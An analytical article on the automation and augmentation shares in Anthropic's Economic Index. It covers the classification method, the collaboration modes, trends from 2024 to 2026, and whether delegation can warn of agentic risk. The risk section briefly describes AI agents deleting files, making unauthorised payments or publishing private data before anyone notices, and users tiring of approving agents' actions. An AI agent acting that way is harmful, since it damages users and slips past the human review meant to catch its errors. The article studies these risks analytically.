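# Automation and Augmentation Shares in AI Usage Data as an Indicator of Agentic Risk

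## What do automation and augmentation mean in AI usage data?

AI usage data are records of what people ask an AI product to do and how the exchange goes. A few of the companies that run language models publish statistics about these records. One of these statistics divides use into automation, where a person hands a task to the AI, and augmentation, where the person works on the task with it. The best-known source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets that the AI company Anthropic has published since February 2025 about the use of its Claude models. On the index's dashboard, Anthropic explains the distinction as whether people prefer "to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude".

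The automation share is the percentage of sampled conversations that carry one of two labels, directive or feedback loop. The augmentation share is the percentage that carry one of three others: task iteration, learning or validation. A classifier assigns the labels. In this setting that means a language model with a written instruction to read a record of use and name its category. The first published figures, 43% automation and 57% augmentation, came from Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*

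### Where the distinction comes from

Economists used both terms long before anyone applied them to chatbots. In the task-based approach that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out in 2003, a job is a bundle of tasks, such as debugging code or cutting hair, and either a worker or a machine can do each one. Automation means that a machine substitutes for labour by taking over a task. In augmentation, the technology complements labour by doing one part of the job and making the worker more productive at the rest. Autor argued in 2015 that this complementarity can raise the demand for labour, which helps explain why so many jobs remain despite automation. In a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018, automation displaces workers from old tasks but can also create new ones.

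In this literature, automation and augmentation are effects on the demand for labour, measured through wages, hiring and output. Chat transcripts contain none of these, so Handa and colleagues instead measured how far the user takes part in the work. That is a sensible substitute, but it changes what the words mean. If a bookkeeper pastes in forty invoices and asks Claude to sort them by category, the index counts the conversation as automation. But if the bookkeeper spends the saved hour advising clients, and the firm hires a second bookkeeper to meet the new demand, an economist would call the same event augmentation. Conversely, a shop owner who goes through six drafts of an advertisement with Claude, and so never hires a copywriter, adds to the augmentation share, though an economist would call this automation.

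Handa and colleagues acknowledge that users may edit a reply after copying it out of the chat window, so the true augmentation share may be higher than 57%. They also grant that automating a simple task can extend a person's abilities when the task is part of larger work that the person directs.

### How a conversation becomes part of a share

Handa and colleagues first sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, from the week of 16 to 23 December 2024. The sample included users on the Free and Pro plans and excluded business customers. The paper covers more than four million conversations, but the automation figure comes only from that week. Anthropic (2026), in its January report *Economic primitives*, dates the same figure to January 2025, which is the date now usually given.

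The researchers analysed these conversations with Clio, an internal Anthropic tool in which Claude models read them instead of the researchers. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), the tool first extracts "facets" from each conversation, which are attributes such as its topic, language or number of turns. It then turns one facet, such as the topic, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A standard algorithm called k-means groups neighbouring texts into clusters. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at about $49.

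Clio has privacy safeguards at every stage. The models that summarise conversations and clusters have instructions to omit private details. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the cluster summaries and removes any that still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes this check as a grade from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, such as differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person), because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. They rely on tests instead, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no cluster containing private data.

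They also tested whether Clio describes a body of conversations correctly. On 19,476 synthetic transcripts with a known mix of topics, it recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio identifies topics accurately, but weaker evidence for the automation share, because distinguishing delegation from collaboration is a different problem from distinguishing topics.

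For the index, Handa and colleagues kept Clio's facets and privacy rules but replaced its free-form clusters with a fixed list of task statements from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first screened each conversation with a yes-or-no question about whether it "possibly" involved an occupational task. This screen was loose, and 23% of the conversations that passed it had nothing to do with work. Most of those matched an O*NET task anyway. Someone planning their own diet, for instance, is counted under the work of dietitians. A match therefore identifies a type of task but gives little information about who the user is.

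O*NET has 19,530 task statements, too many to show Claude at once, so the researchers organised them into a tree. They embedded every statement, clustered the embeddings into groups of about 40, and had Claude propose broader tasks covering each group. Claude then removed duplicates, assigned each statement to the broader task that fit it best, and renamed the broader tasks to match their contents. The tree has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and the original statements at the bottom. To classify a conversation, Claude chooses the best match at each level, from the top down to a single statement. When the researchers allowed up to three statements per conversation, the results looked similar.

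Human reviewers checked 150 of these placements and found 95.3% acceptable at the top level, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom. Handa and colleagues also repeated the analysis on a different sample, matching whole Clio clusters to O*NET instead of single conversations. The two methods agreed closely on broad occupational categories, where the lowest Pearson correlation was 0.95 and the lowest rank correlations were 0.95 (Spearman) and 0.82 (Kendall). They agreed much less on individual tasks, where the lowest values were 0.47, 0.22 and 0.18, respectively. Much of the gap arises because many O*NET statements nearly duplicate one another. An automation share for a broad occupational group is therefore more reliable than one for a single task.

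The automation share depends on a label that Claude assigns in response to a separate prompt. Claude receives the conversation and one-line definitions of five collaboration patterns, writes two or three sentences of reasoning, and names one pattern. If a conversation mixes several patterns, Claude is told to choose the one that appears most often. It may also answer "None" when it is unsure or has too little context, and is encouraged to do so "liberally". Clio then combines the label with the O*NET task to give a breakdown of patterns for each task, and the researchers add the patterns up into two groups.

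Finally, Handa and colleagues drop every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, to protect users and reduce statistical noise. The published task data therefore cannot show a practice that only four accounts follow, however unusual.

### The five modes

The definitions below paraphrase the 2025 prompt. The examples are invented.

| Mode | Group | Definition | Example |
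|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user delegates the whole task, with minimal interaction | A landlord pastes in some notes and asks for a letter about a rent increase. Claude writes it and the conversation ends. |
| Feedback loop | Automation | User and AI go back and forth to complete a task, and the user mainly reports what happened in the environment | A student runs a script that Claude wrote, pastes in the error message, runs the corrected version and pastes in the next error. |
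| Task iteration | Augmentation | User and AI go back and forth to complete a task, and the user refines the AI's output | A restaurant owner asks for a menu text, then for a warmer opening, then for shorter descriptions of the dishes. |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants an explanation or understanding, not a finished task | A gardener asks why tomato leaves curl and how watering affects them. |
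| Validation | Augmentation | The user has the AI check the user's own work | A volunteer pastes in her own Spanish translation of a leaflet and asks whether it contains mistakes. |

In the first sample, most directive conversations involved writing and other content generation, such as business emails and schoolwork. Nearly all feedback loops were about code. Task iteration was common in web page design and in work on CVs and cover letters. Learning conversations covered topics ranging from martial law to digestive health. Validation was the smallest category, and almost all of it involved translation.

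### Doubtful cases

Feedback loops and task iteration are the hardest modes to tell apart. Both involve several rounds and an active user, but feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation. Under the 2025 prompt, the user in a feedback loop mostly reports what happened outside the conversation, while the user in task iteration mostly gives their own judgement of the draft. A programmer who spends an hour relaying eleven error messages therefore counts towards automation, and a manager who asks for one round of changes to a slide counts towards augmentation.

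There is a case for counting feedback loops as automation. The programmer in the example relays messages between Claude and the computer, and adds little that a coding agent with access to the same computer could not find out for itself. If the AI had that access, the feedback loop would become a directive request. But this reasoning holds only when "feedback" means feedback from the environment, and Anthropic's later descriptions are looser. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines feedback loops as cases where users automate tasks and give Claude feedback "as needed". Anthropic's June 2026 report on the index illustrates the mode with a user who wants an email edited and then asks for a more casual tone. By the 2025 definition, that user is refining an output, which is task iteration. Handa and colleagues' example of task iteration has the same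 form, with a user who reads a draft marketing strategy and asks for some concrete metrics.

Short conversations are also hard to classify. A single question and answer involves as little back-and-forth as any directive request, but it counts as augmentation if the user wanted to understand something, and the classifier has to infer that purpose from the wording. Handa and colleagues found many directive conversations in which Claude solved geometry problems with calculations and proofs. Some of the students who asked presumably studied the proofs afterwards and others will have copied them out, but the transcripts could be identical in both cases.

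The label also does not record how much decision-making the user delegated to the AI. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. Anthropic has scored AI autonomy separately since that report.

Some conversations fit none of the five modes, so the shares depend on whether the total includes them. The original figures, 57% augmentation and 43% automation, add up to 100%. *Economic primitives* restated the first sample as 56% augmentation and 41% automation, and noted that Claude sometimes finds no matching mode. Those conversations are presumably the missing 3%. Excluding them from the total gives roughly 58% and 42%, which matches the original figures to within rounding. Either method is defensible, but comparing the original paper's 43% with a later figure that keeps unlabelled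 conversations in the total introduces an error of about two points.

The model was told to answer "None" liberally but did so for only about 3% of conversations, so most of the doubtful cases described above must have received a definite label.

### The surfaces

A surface is the product through which someone uses a model, and the index now draws on four:

- Claude.ai is Anthropic's chat product for the general public.
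- Claude Code is a coding agent, meaning that it can carry out programming work with tools as well as write about it.
- Cowork offers similar long-running agent sessions for work other than programming.
- The first-party API is the interface through which developers buy access directly from Anthropic and build Claude into their own software.

The founding paper covered Claude.ai alone. Appel and colleagues added the first-party API in September 2025. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, but an API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because nothing links an API request to earlier ones. Modes that depend on several rounds of exchange are harder to recognise in a single pair. In the March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude Code traffic forms a large part of the API sample and that the agent splits a piece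 of coding work into smaller calls, each of which receives its own task label. By June the company was reporting chat and Cowork together as "Claude conversations". The term "automation share" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which products or API traffic it covers.

### What the index was built to study

Handa and colleagues wanted to know how AI is changing work. Earlier research had mostly forecast which occupations AI could affect, run experiments on single tasks or surveyed workers. None of these methods could follow actual use across the economy as models improved, but usage records could. Handa and colleagues used such records to study which tasks people bring to Claude, how deeply AI use reaches into each occupation, how use varies with wages and required training, and how it splits between automation and augmentation. The findings are meant for policymakers who may need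 time to prepare for displacement in some sectors or to support productivity gains in others.

Appel and colleagues likewise used the split to think about consequences for workers. They found more directive use in 2025 and considered two explanations. If the increase came from better models being able to take over more tasks, the people who do those tasks faced a greater risk of displacement. If it came from users learning to delegate, workers who adapt quickly could expect more demand for their labour and higher wages.

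The data are limited even for this purpose. The transcripts do not show whether people paste Claude's answers into a live system, check them against another source or throw them away. Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce, since computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37.2% of the first sample, far above their share of US employment. In its announcement of a tool for querying the index, Anthropic cautions that the data reflect patterns in Claude usage and not the labour market as a whole.

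Handa and colleagues write of "leading indicators", but they mean indicators of economic outcomes. Clio, by contrast, had a safety purpose from the start. Tamkin and colleagues used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam through the free version of Claude.ai, and Anthropic banned the accounts. They found the network by looking for coordinated patterns across many accounts, not by judging whether any single conversation looked like automation or augmentation.

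## Why might rising delegation warn of risks from AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Agentic risk is the risk that those actions cause harm, whether through error, misuse or misaligned goals. Records of past incidents are a slow way to track this risk. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases hold only the harms that someone noticed, reported and made public.

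The delegation share looks attractive by comparison because Anthropic updates the figures every few months, and because people presumably hand work to an AI before that work goes wrong. "Delegation share" here means either the automation share or the directive share (the percentage of conversations labelled directive alone), where the difference does not matter.

### What people have read into the shares

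Handa and colleagues hoped to find economic "leading indicators of future impact" that would give policymakers "crucial lead time to respond to shifts in how AI transforms work". In *Learning curves*, Anthropic describes the index as an effort to understand AI's economic impacts "as early as possible", and suggests that the move of coding tasks from Claude.ai to the API "may signal more imminent transformation of work". Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) used the same data to warn that people who do sales outreach and trading were "in more danger of seeing that part of their job go away", because automated sales outreach and automated trading had doubled their share of use in three months. Anthropic also looked for "early signals" about knowledge work in some 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

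Appel and colleagues wrote in the index's September 2025 report that "directive automation is accelerating" and that "users are entrusting Claude with more autonomy". Four months later, Anthropic wrote in *Economic primitives* that the underlying trend was "still toward greater automation" but that the August figures had overstated its speed.

A claim like this can be true and have no bearing on safety. If a million people who used to polish translations with Claude started accepting the first version, automation would speed up without any agent having done anything. Appel and colleagues were writing about chat conversations and the labour market, although the phrase about entrusting Claude with autonomy is easy to read as a safety claim.

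Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to treating usage data as evidence about safety. Its researchers found that most agent actions carried little risk, but they expect "the frontier of risk and autonomy to expand" as agents spread from software into higher-stakes fields. They measured how long Claude Code works before it stops and how often users let it act without approval, and had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of individual actions, rather than relying on the automation share.

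### From delegation to harm

To get from the delegation share to agentic risk, one has to join up claims that different authors make separately:

1. People delegate more as they come to trust AI models more.
2. They watch delegated work less closely than work they do together with the AI.
3. They carry the habits they form in chat over to agents with tools.
4. The more agents do unwatched, the more chances there are for harm.

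If all four hold, delegation in chat should rise before unwatched agent actions do, giving companies and regulators time to prepare.

Appel and colleagues suggested trust as one reason for the rise in directive use. Claude Code usage provides more direct evidence. In the autonomy study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust building gradually, though some users may simply have taken a while to change a default setting that required approval for every action.

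In chat, more experienced users delegate less. *Learning curves* found that people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give directive requests, and more likely to iterate. Anthropic acknowledges that this "pushes back against" its earlier hypothesis that experienced users would automate more. Experience may not explain the difference, since the early joiners may always have worked differently and those who disliked Claude had already left. Still, the finding makes it harder to interpret a rising automation share as rising trust.

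People may check AI's work less closely when they delegate more. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of careful use in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. Users who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times more likely to question its reasoning than users who did not, and four times more likely to notice missing context. This fits the argument, but it is only a correlation, and a difficult task could prompt both the refining and the questioning. The sample also left out conversations with a single exchange, which are the clearest cases of delegation.

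In the same study, Claude produced an artifact, such as code or a document, in about an eighth of the conversations. Users in these conversations were 9.7 percentage points more likely to iterate but less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1). So users can keep iterating without examining the work, though they may have checked it outside the chat.

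The claim about habits matters most for timing, because the chat share can give advance notice of what people do with agents only if their behaviour changes in chat first and then spreads. Anthropic reports that preliminary results from Claude Code conversations were consistent with those from Claude.ai, which mildly supports the claim.

But people also seem to delegate differently depending on the product they use. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated the decision-making left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations, and about two thirds of that gap arose because users delegated more of the same tasks. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when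 Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, so the choice of model does not account for it.

Claude Code and the chat app have different users, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the product from the habits of the people who choose it. A better test would be to track the same people as they start using an agent. If the product matters most, delegation could jump as soon as people switch to agents, without first rising in chat.

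*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists harmful things an agent may do before anyone notices, such as deleting files, making unauthorised payments or publishing private data. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, says the report likewise warns that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

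Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem can make itself worse. When an agent keeps asking for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Over longer periods, people who rely on automation lose practice in the skills they would need to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research, but they wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from settings other than AI agents.

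The main objection is that a person's presence may not prevent much harm. La Malfa and colleagues used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents take on 2,078 work tasks. They labelled each scenario as augmentation, where the agent supports a worker, or automation, where the agent does the task without a worker. The largest category was erroneous actions, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, and 69.5% of those scenarios fell under augmentation, with a worker acting on the agent's mistake. They conclude that "augmentation is not inherently safe". Other categories support the argument better, since 90.9% of the scenarios about financial losses and 83.5% of those about operational failures fell under automation.

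These percentages describe scenarios a model could generate and do not measure how often such things happen. The 45 workers who reviewed a sample found the scenarios plausible, but that is a much weaker test than comparing them with real incident rates. The objection does not depend on the numbers, however, because a falling delegation share could accompany growing harm if people often act on bad advice from an AI they are working with.

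### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a measure that regularly moves before the outcome it is meant to warn of. For example, economists use building permits to anticipate construction, because builders normally need a permit before starting work and most who get one go on to build. The delegation share would have to meet four conditions to be useful in the same way.

To warn of agentic risk, the automation share would have to measure a relevant quantity or something closely tied to it. A reasonable choice is the number of unattended consequential actions, meaning actions by an AI that change something that matters and that no person reviews before they take effect. The share is based on styles of conversation, so its value depends on how closely those styles are linked to such actions.

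Delegation would also have to rise before unattended actions do, and early enough for the warning to be useful. *Learning curves* uses data from 5 to 12 February 2026, but Anthropic published it on 24 March, almost six weeks later. If unattended actions rise within a month of a rise in delegation, readers learn of both too late. Agent sessions are particularly hard to warn about, because a user may delegate a task and the agent may do the damage on the same afternoon.

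An indicator also has to rise or fall consistently with what it predicts. More building permits mean more construction, but a higher delegation share in chat doesn't necessarily mean more agent activity. When programmers move their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, many delegated tasks leave the chat data, so the delegation share in chat could fall while agents take on more work.

Finally, the indicator should rarely give false alarms. The directive share on Claude.ai rose from 27% in the first sample to 39% in August 2025, then fell to 32% by November. An official who had treated the August figure as the start of a steep climb would have been wrong within three months. Waiting for a longer run of increases before raising the alarm could avoid such mistakes, but would leave less time to act. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether the share has risen before any recorded harm.

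### Counting unattended actions

Simple arithmetic shows how much the share could contribute. Let A be the number of unattended consequential actions that come out of delegated work in some period. Then

A = N × d × t × c × (1 − r)

where

- N is the number of interactions with the AI;
- d is the delegation share, as a fraction;
- t is the fraction of delegated interactions in which the AI has tools that can change something;
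- c is the fraction of those in which it takes a consequential action;
- r is the fraction of those actions that a person reviews before they take effect.

For simplicity, the formula assumes at most one consequential action per interaction, although a long agent session could contain many. It is an accounting identity, so it holds by definition and implies nothing about causes.

Take some invented figures: N = 1,000,000, d = 0.4, t = 0.1, c = 0.01 and r = 0.7. Users delegate 400,000 interactions. In 40,000 of these the AI has tools that can change something, and in 400 it takes a consequential action. People review 280 of those actions in advance, which leaves 120 unattended. (The real values need evidence of their own, though for a sense of scale, Anthropic judged 0.8% of agent actions on its public API to be irreversible.)

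| Change from the starting figures | A |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| d rises to 0.5 | 150 |
| N triples to 3,000,000 | 360 |
| t triples to 0.3 | 360 |
| d rises to 0.5 and r falls to 0.6 | 200 |
| d rises to 0.5 and r rises to 0.8 | 100 |
| d falls to 0.35 and t doubles to 0.2 | 210 |

A ten-point rise in the delegation share adds only 30 actions here. The share, d, also cannot exceed 1. If users delegated every interaction, A would be 300, still fewer than the 360 that result from tripling the number of interactions or giving three times as many of them working tools. N has no upper limit, and t could grow tenfold from its starting value.

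In the last two rows of the table, the share moves in the opposite direction to unattended actions. In one, people delegate more but review more carefully, and unattended actions fall. In the other, they delegate less, but twice as much of what they delegate goes to an AI with tools, and unattended actions rise by three quarters.

The best argument for watching the indicator is that delegation and review may not move independently. If trust leads people both to delegate more and to review less, so that d rises to 0.5 while r falls to 0.6, A goes from 120 to 200. The rise in d alone would bring A only to 150, so the rising share would indicate a larger increase in A than it causes. This argument needs evidence that d and r do move together. A company can also change r on its own by altering a default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes such a change, away from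 asking users to approve actions one by one, which doesn't require anyone to delegate a larger share of their work.

A counts opportunities for harm, not actual harms. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and that the new mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, A could rise while actual harm stayed level or fell. A also leaves out the cases that La Malfa and colleagues worry about, in which a person works alongside the AI and acts on its mistake. Even for the delegated work A covers, the delegation share is one of five factors, and a change in it does not show what happened to the other four.

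## How has the automation share moved since January 2025?

On Claude.ai, the automation share rose from 41% in the first sample to 49% in August 2025, then fell to 45% in November and about 44% in February 2026. The directive share varied more. The comparable series ends there because Anthropic changed how it samples conversations for its June 2026 report and gave no headline automation share.

### The figures

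| Sample dates | Surface | Sample size | Classifier | Automation | Directive | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 Dec 2024 (usually dated January 2025) | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | 1 million | Earlier Claude model | 41% | 27% | 56% |
| Feb–Mar 2025 | Claude.ai | – | Sonnet 3.7 | Below augmentation | – | Above automation |
| 4–11 Aug 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | 1 million | Sonnet 4 | 49% | 39% | 47% |
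| 13–20 Nov 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max) | 1 million | Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 32% | 52% |
| 5–12 Feb 2026 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max) | 1 million | Same system as November | 44% | About 32% (estimate) | 53% |
| 4–11 Aug 2025 | First-party API | 1 million | Sonnet 4 | 77% | – | 12% |
| 13–20 Nov 2025 | First-party API | 1 million | Sonnet 4.5 | About 75% | 64% | – |
| 5–12 Feb 2026 | First-party API | 1 million | Same system as November | Sharply lower | – | Slightly higher |

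A dash marks a value that does not appear in the main text of Anthropic's reports from September 2025 onwards. All percentages are shares of all conversations, including unlabelled ones, which is why the first row has 41% rather than the original 43%.

Appel and colleagues give the second sample's date only as February and March 2025. Augmentation must still have been ahead then, because they describe August as the first time automation overtook it. Automation therefore moved ahead between the spring and August.

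For February 2026, the main text of Anthropic's report mentions only a slight increase in augmentation on Claude.ai. The percentages in the table come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the full PDF, and the trade site PPC Land also gives 53% for augmentation. These figures are plausible because they match Anthropic's description of the change and leave 3% of conversations without a label, the same as in November. But they are second-hand, and because they are rounded, a one-point difference could reflect a real change of anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Business Data Solutions also says the classification system has not changed since November, but Anthropic may still have used a different model.

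The February directive share is an estimate from a breakdown that Business Data Solutions reproduces. Among people who had joined Claude within the previous six months, 38.1% of labelled conversations were directive and 11.7% were feedback loops, which makes 49.8% automation. Among longer-standing users, the figures were 29.4% and 12.1%, or 41.5% automation. An overall share of 44% is equivalent to 45.4% of labelled conversations. If w is the fraction of conversations that came from newer users, then

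49.8w + 41.5(1 − w) = 45.4

so w is about 0.47. The same mix gives a directive share of about 33.5% of labelled conversations, or a little over 32% of all conversations. The estimate doesn't have to be exact to be useful, because no mix of the two groups could bring the directive share back up to August's 39%.

Country figures need more care because small samples can make the automation share look too low. The public dataset that Handa and colleagues began lists 4,704 conversations from the United Arab Emirates in the February 2026 sample. Directive requests made up 32.6% and feedback loops 9.3%, for an automation share of 41.9%. Andorra has only 74 conversations, and the dataset gives no count for its feedback loops, presumably because there were fewer than 15. It instead lists 16 Andorran conversations as "not classified". Andorra's automation share therefore appears to be 20%, but the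 true figure could be almost twice that.

### Directive requests and feedback loops

The automation share conceals part of the change, because its two components moved in opposite directions. Subtracting the directive share from the automation share leaves about 14% for feedback loops in the first sample, 10% in August, 13% in November and 12% in February. (Rounding could move each of these by a point.)

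The directive share has risen and fallen more steeply than the automation share. Up to August, the directive share rose by 12 points and the automation share by 8. In November, the directive share fell by 7 points, but feedback loops rose by about 3, so automation fell by only 4. From the first sample to February 2026, the directive share rose by about 5 points and the automation share by about 3.

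Chance explains almost none of these movements. If a million conversations were independent draws, the 95% margin of error on a share of 45% would be

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percentage points. Conversations by the same person tend to resemble one another, so the true margin is wider, but probably nowhere near 4 points.

The more serious doubts are whether one week represents the surrounding months and whether successive classifiers apply the labels in the same way. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the older Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. Anthropic also moved from the 2010 edition of the O*NET occupation codes to the 2019 edition for the February 2026 sample. The change complicates comparisons between tasks but should not affect the overall automation share, because a separate prompt assigns the collaboration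 label.

### The API

The automation share started much higher in API traffic. Appel and colleagues labelled 77% of the August 2025 API records as automation and 12% as augmentation. The remaining 11% had neither label, compared with 3.9% on Claude.ai. Automation outweighed augmentation in 97% of the tasks they observed on the API, but in only 47% of those on Claude.ai. They thought the greater automation on the API was natural because Claude's output there often goes straight to a customer or another program.

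In November, about three quarters of API records were still automation. The directive share was 64%, exactly twice the Claude.ai figure.

Anthropic reported that API automation "decreased sharply" in February 2026, while augmentation increased slightly. Automation, augmentation and unlabelled records add up to 100%, so the unlabelled share must have grown. If automation fell by 20 points and augmentation rose by 3, for example, the unlabelled share would have grown by 17 points. A fall like that would be weak evidence that businesses had started to collaborate more with Claude. One possible cause of the fall is the growing volume of small calls from Claude Code.

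Secondary accounts can give the opposite impression. Business Data Solutions writes that automation was "increasingly concentrated on API", although its table shows the sharp decrease. It cites the doubling of automated sales outreach and trading, but small categories can double while the total falls. In November, writing personalised cold sales emails to businesses made up only 0.47% of Anthropic's API sample.

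### How Anthropic explained the changes

Anthropic's interpretation changed with each release. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues wrote that "directive automation is accelerating". They considered better models, more practised users and a change in the user base as possible causes.

Their supporting evidence came from programming. Between the first sample and August, tasks that involve writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. If Claude makes fewer mistakes, users have less to send back, and more conversations can end after one request. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because the same figures could appear if people started more new projects, whether or not they delegated more of the work.

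"Accelerating" is also a stronger claim than "rising" because it means the rate of increase is growing. The text compares only the first sample with August, and two samples can't show acceleration. The directive share grew by about 1.6 percentage points a month between them. Even at that constant rate, it would have reached 44% in November and 49% in February 2026, but it was about 32% both times.

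In January 2026, Anthropic reported a "broad-based shift back toward augmented use" and judged that the August data had overstated how fast automation was growing. Most of the increase in augmentation came from people refining work with Claude rather than asking it to explain things. Anthropic suggested that new features might have encouraged this, including file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how Claude carries out workflows.

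The same report also links the increase in delegation up to August to improvements in Claude's "platform functionality". Both explanations may be right, since different features can affect people differently. But if new features can account for a rise as easily as a fall, citing them explains little without evidence about the people who used them. Comparing the same users before and after they got file creation, for example, would be more convincing.

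Anthropic still thought that the underlying trend was towards automation, because November's 45% was above the original 41%. That conclusion depends heavily on the first sample, since the trend is downwards when measured from August. The 4-point difference between the first sample and November is also no larger than the difference Appel and colleagues found between two classifiers on the same August conversations. The figures could fit either a slow rise with an unusually high reading in August or a single small increase in 2025 followed by little change.

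The February 2026 sample added no evidence that the automation share was still rising. Augmentation on Claude.ai increased slightly, which Anthropic attributed in its March report to small gains in validation and learning.

Another measure of delegation, the average AI autonomy score on Claude.ai, rose from 3.38 out of 5 in November to 3.41 in February, according to Business Data Solutions. The difference is statistically significant because the samples are large. But neither this rise nor the one-point fall in the automation share is big enough to support a claim that people had begun to use Claude very differently.

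### The break in June 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI", because more sessions consisted of long-running work by agents. For its index, Anthropic now samples a small part of the traffic every day instead of using a seven-day sample for each report. It also combines chat with Cowork, keeps the API separate, and publishes the results by month.

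Continuous sampling improves on seven-day samples, which can fall in an unusual week. A seven-day sample does cover both weekdays, when personal use makes up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations, and weekends, when it rises to just under 50%. But questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and the February sample fell during the winter break for students in some countries. With daily data, an analyst can see such events and either average over them or leave them out.

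Combined figures for chat and Cowork are harder to compare with the older figures. To use invented numbers, suppose the automation share stayed at 44% in chat and was 70% in Cowork. If Cowork made up a tenth of conversations, the overall share would be 46.6%. If Cowork grew to a fifth, the overall share would be 49.2%, slightly above the August 2025 peak, even though nobody had changed how they used chat.

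The June report uses the automation share only to compare people who answered a survey. Anthropic linked about 9,700 respondents to their usage from mid-May to early June. For each person, it sampled up to 20 sessions across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, excluding anyone with fewer than five. People with higher automation shares expected AI to take on more of their work over the next year and were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects.

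These personal shares cannot extend the older series, even apart from the inclusion of Claude Code, because averaging them counts every respondent equally. The older figures count every conversation equally, which gives heavy users more influence. If one person automates 45 of 90 conversations and another automates 1 of 10, the share of all conversations is 46%, but the average personal share is 30%. Individual shares are also coarse, since a respondent with five sessions can only score 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

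The result would also depend on who answered. Women made up only 12% of the linked respondents, and their automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's after Anthropic adjusted for occupation. That gap is larger than the change in the Claude.ai series between the first sample and February 2026.

To connect the old and new series, Anthropic would have to measure the same period both ways. It could take one week of the new data, remove the Cowork sessions, and label the remaining chats with the earlier prompt and classifier. The difference between that result and the new monthly figure would be the part of any change that came from the method. This correction would not stay accurate indefinitely, because Cowork's share of conversations may keep growing. Separate monthly figures for chat and Cowork would solve that problem. Without either the correction or separate figures, a chart of the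 automation share should have a gap after February 2026.

Anthropic does not appear to have released a later edition. In mid-November 2026, its dashboard for the index still gave 26 June as the date of the last update. *Working with AI* (2026), which Anthropic published on 23 November, is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The people interviewed reported that hiring had slowed but that layoffs were rare, and that AI was often most useful where companies had redesigned jobs around it. Such interviews can help explain why a company delegates work, but they do not add a data point to the series. The most recent comparable figure for Claude.ai therefore covers a single week in February 2026.

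## How much can the classifier move the share by itself?

Changing the classifier can move the automation share by 4 percentage points even when the conversations stay the same. Appel and colleagues found a share of 49% when Sonnet 4 labelled their August 2025 sample, and 45% when they relabelled it with Sonnet 3.7.

The automation share rose by 8 points between the first sample and August, but by only 4 if Sonnet 3.7's figure replaces Sonnet 4's. Even that smaller rise compares labels from two different models, because Handa and colleagues labelled the first sample with a model earlier than Sonnet 3.7.

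The evidence that delegation rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose. Appel and colleagues used Sonnet 3.7 to classify both the February–March 2025 sample and the re-run. They report that directive conversations still increased significantly with the same classifier, but they do not say by how much.

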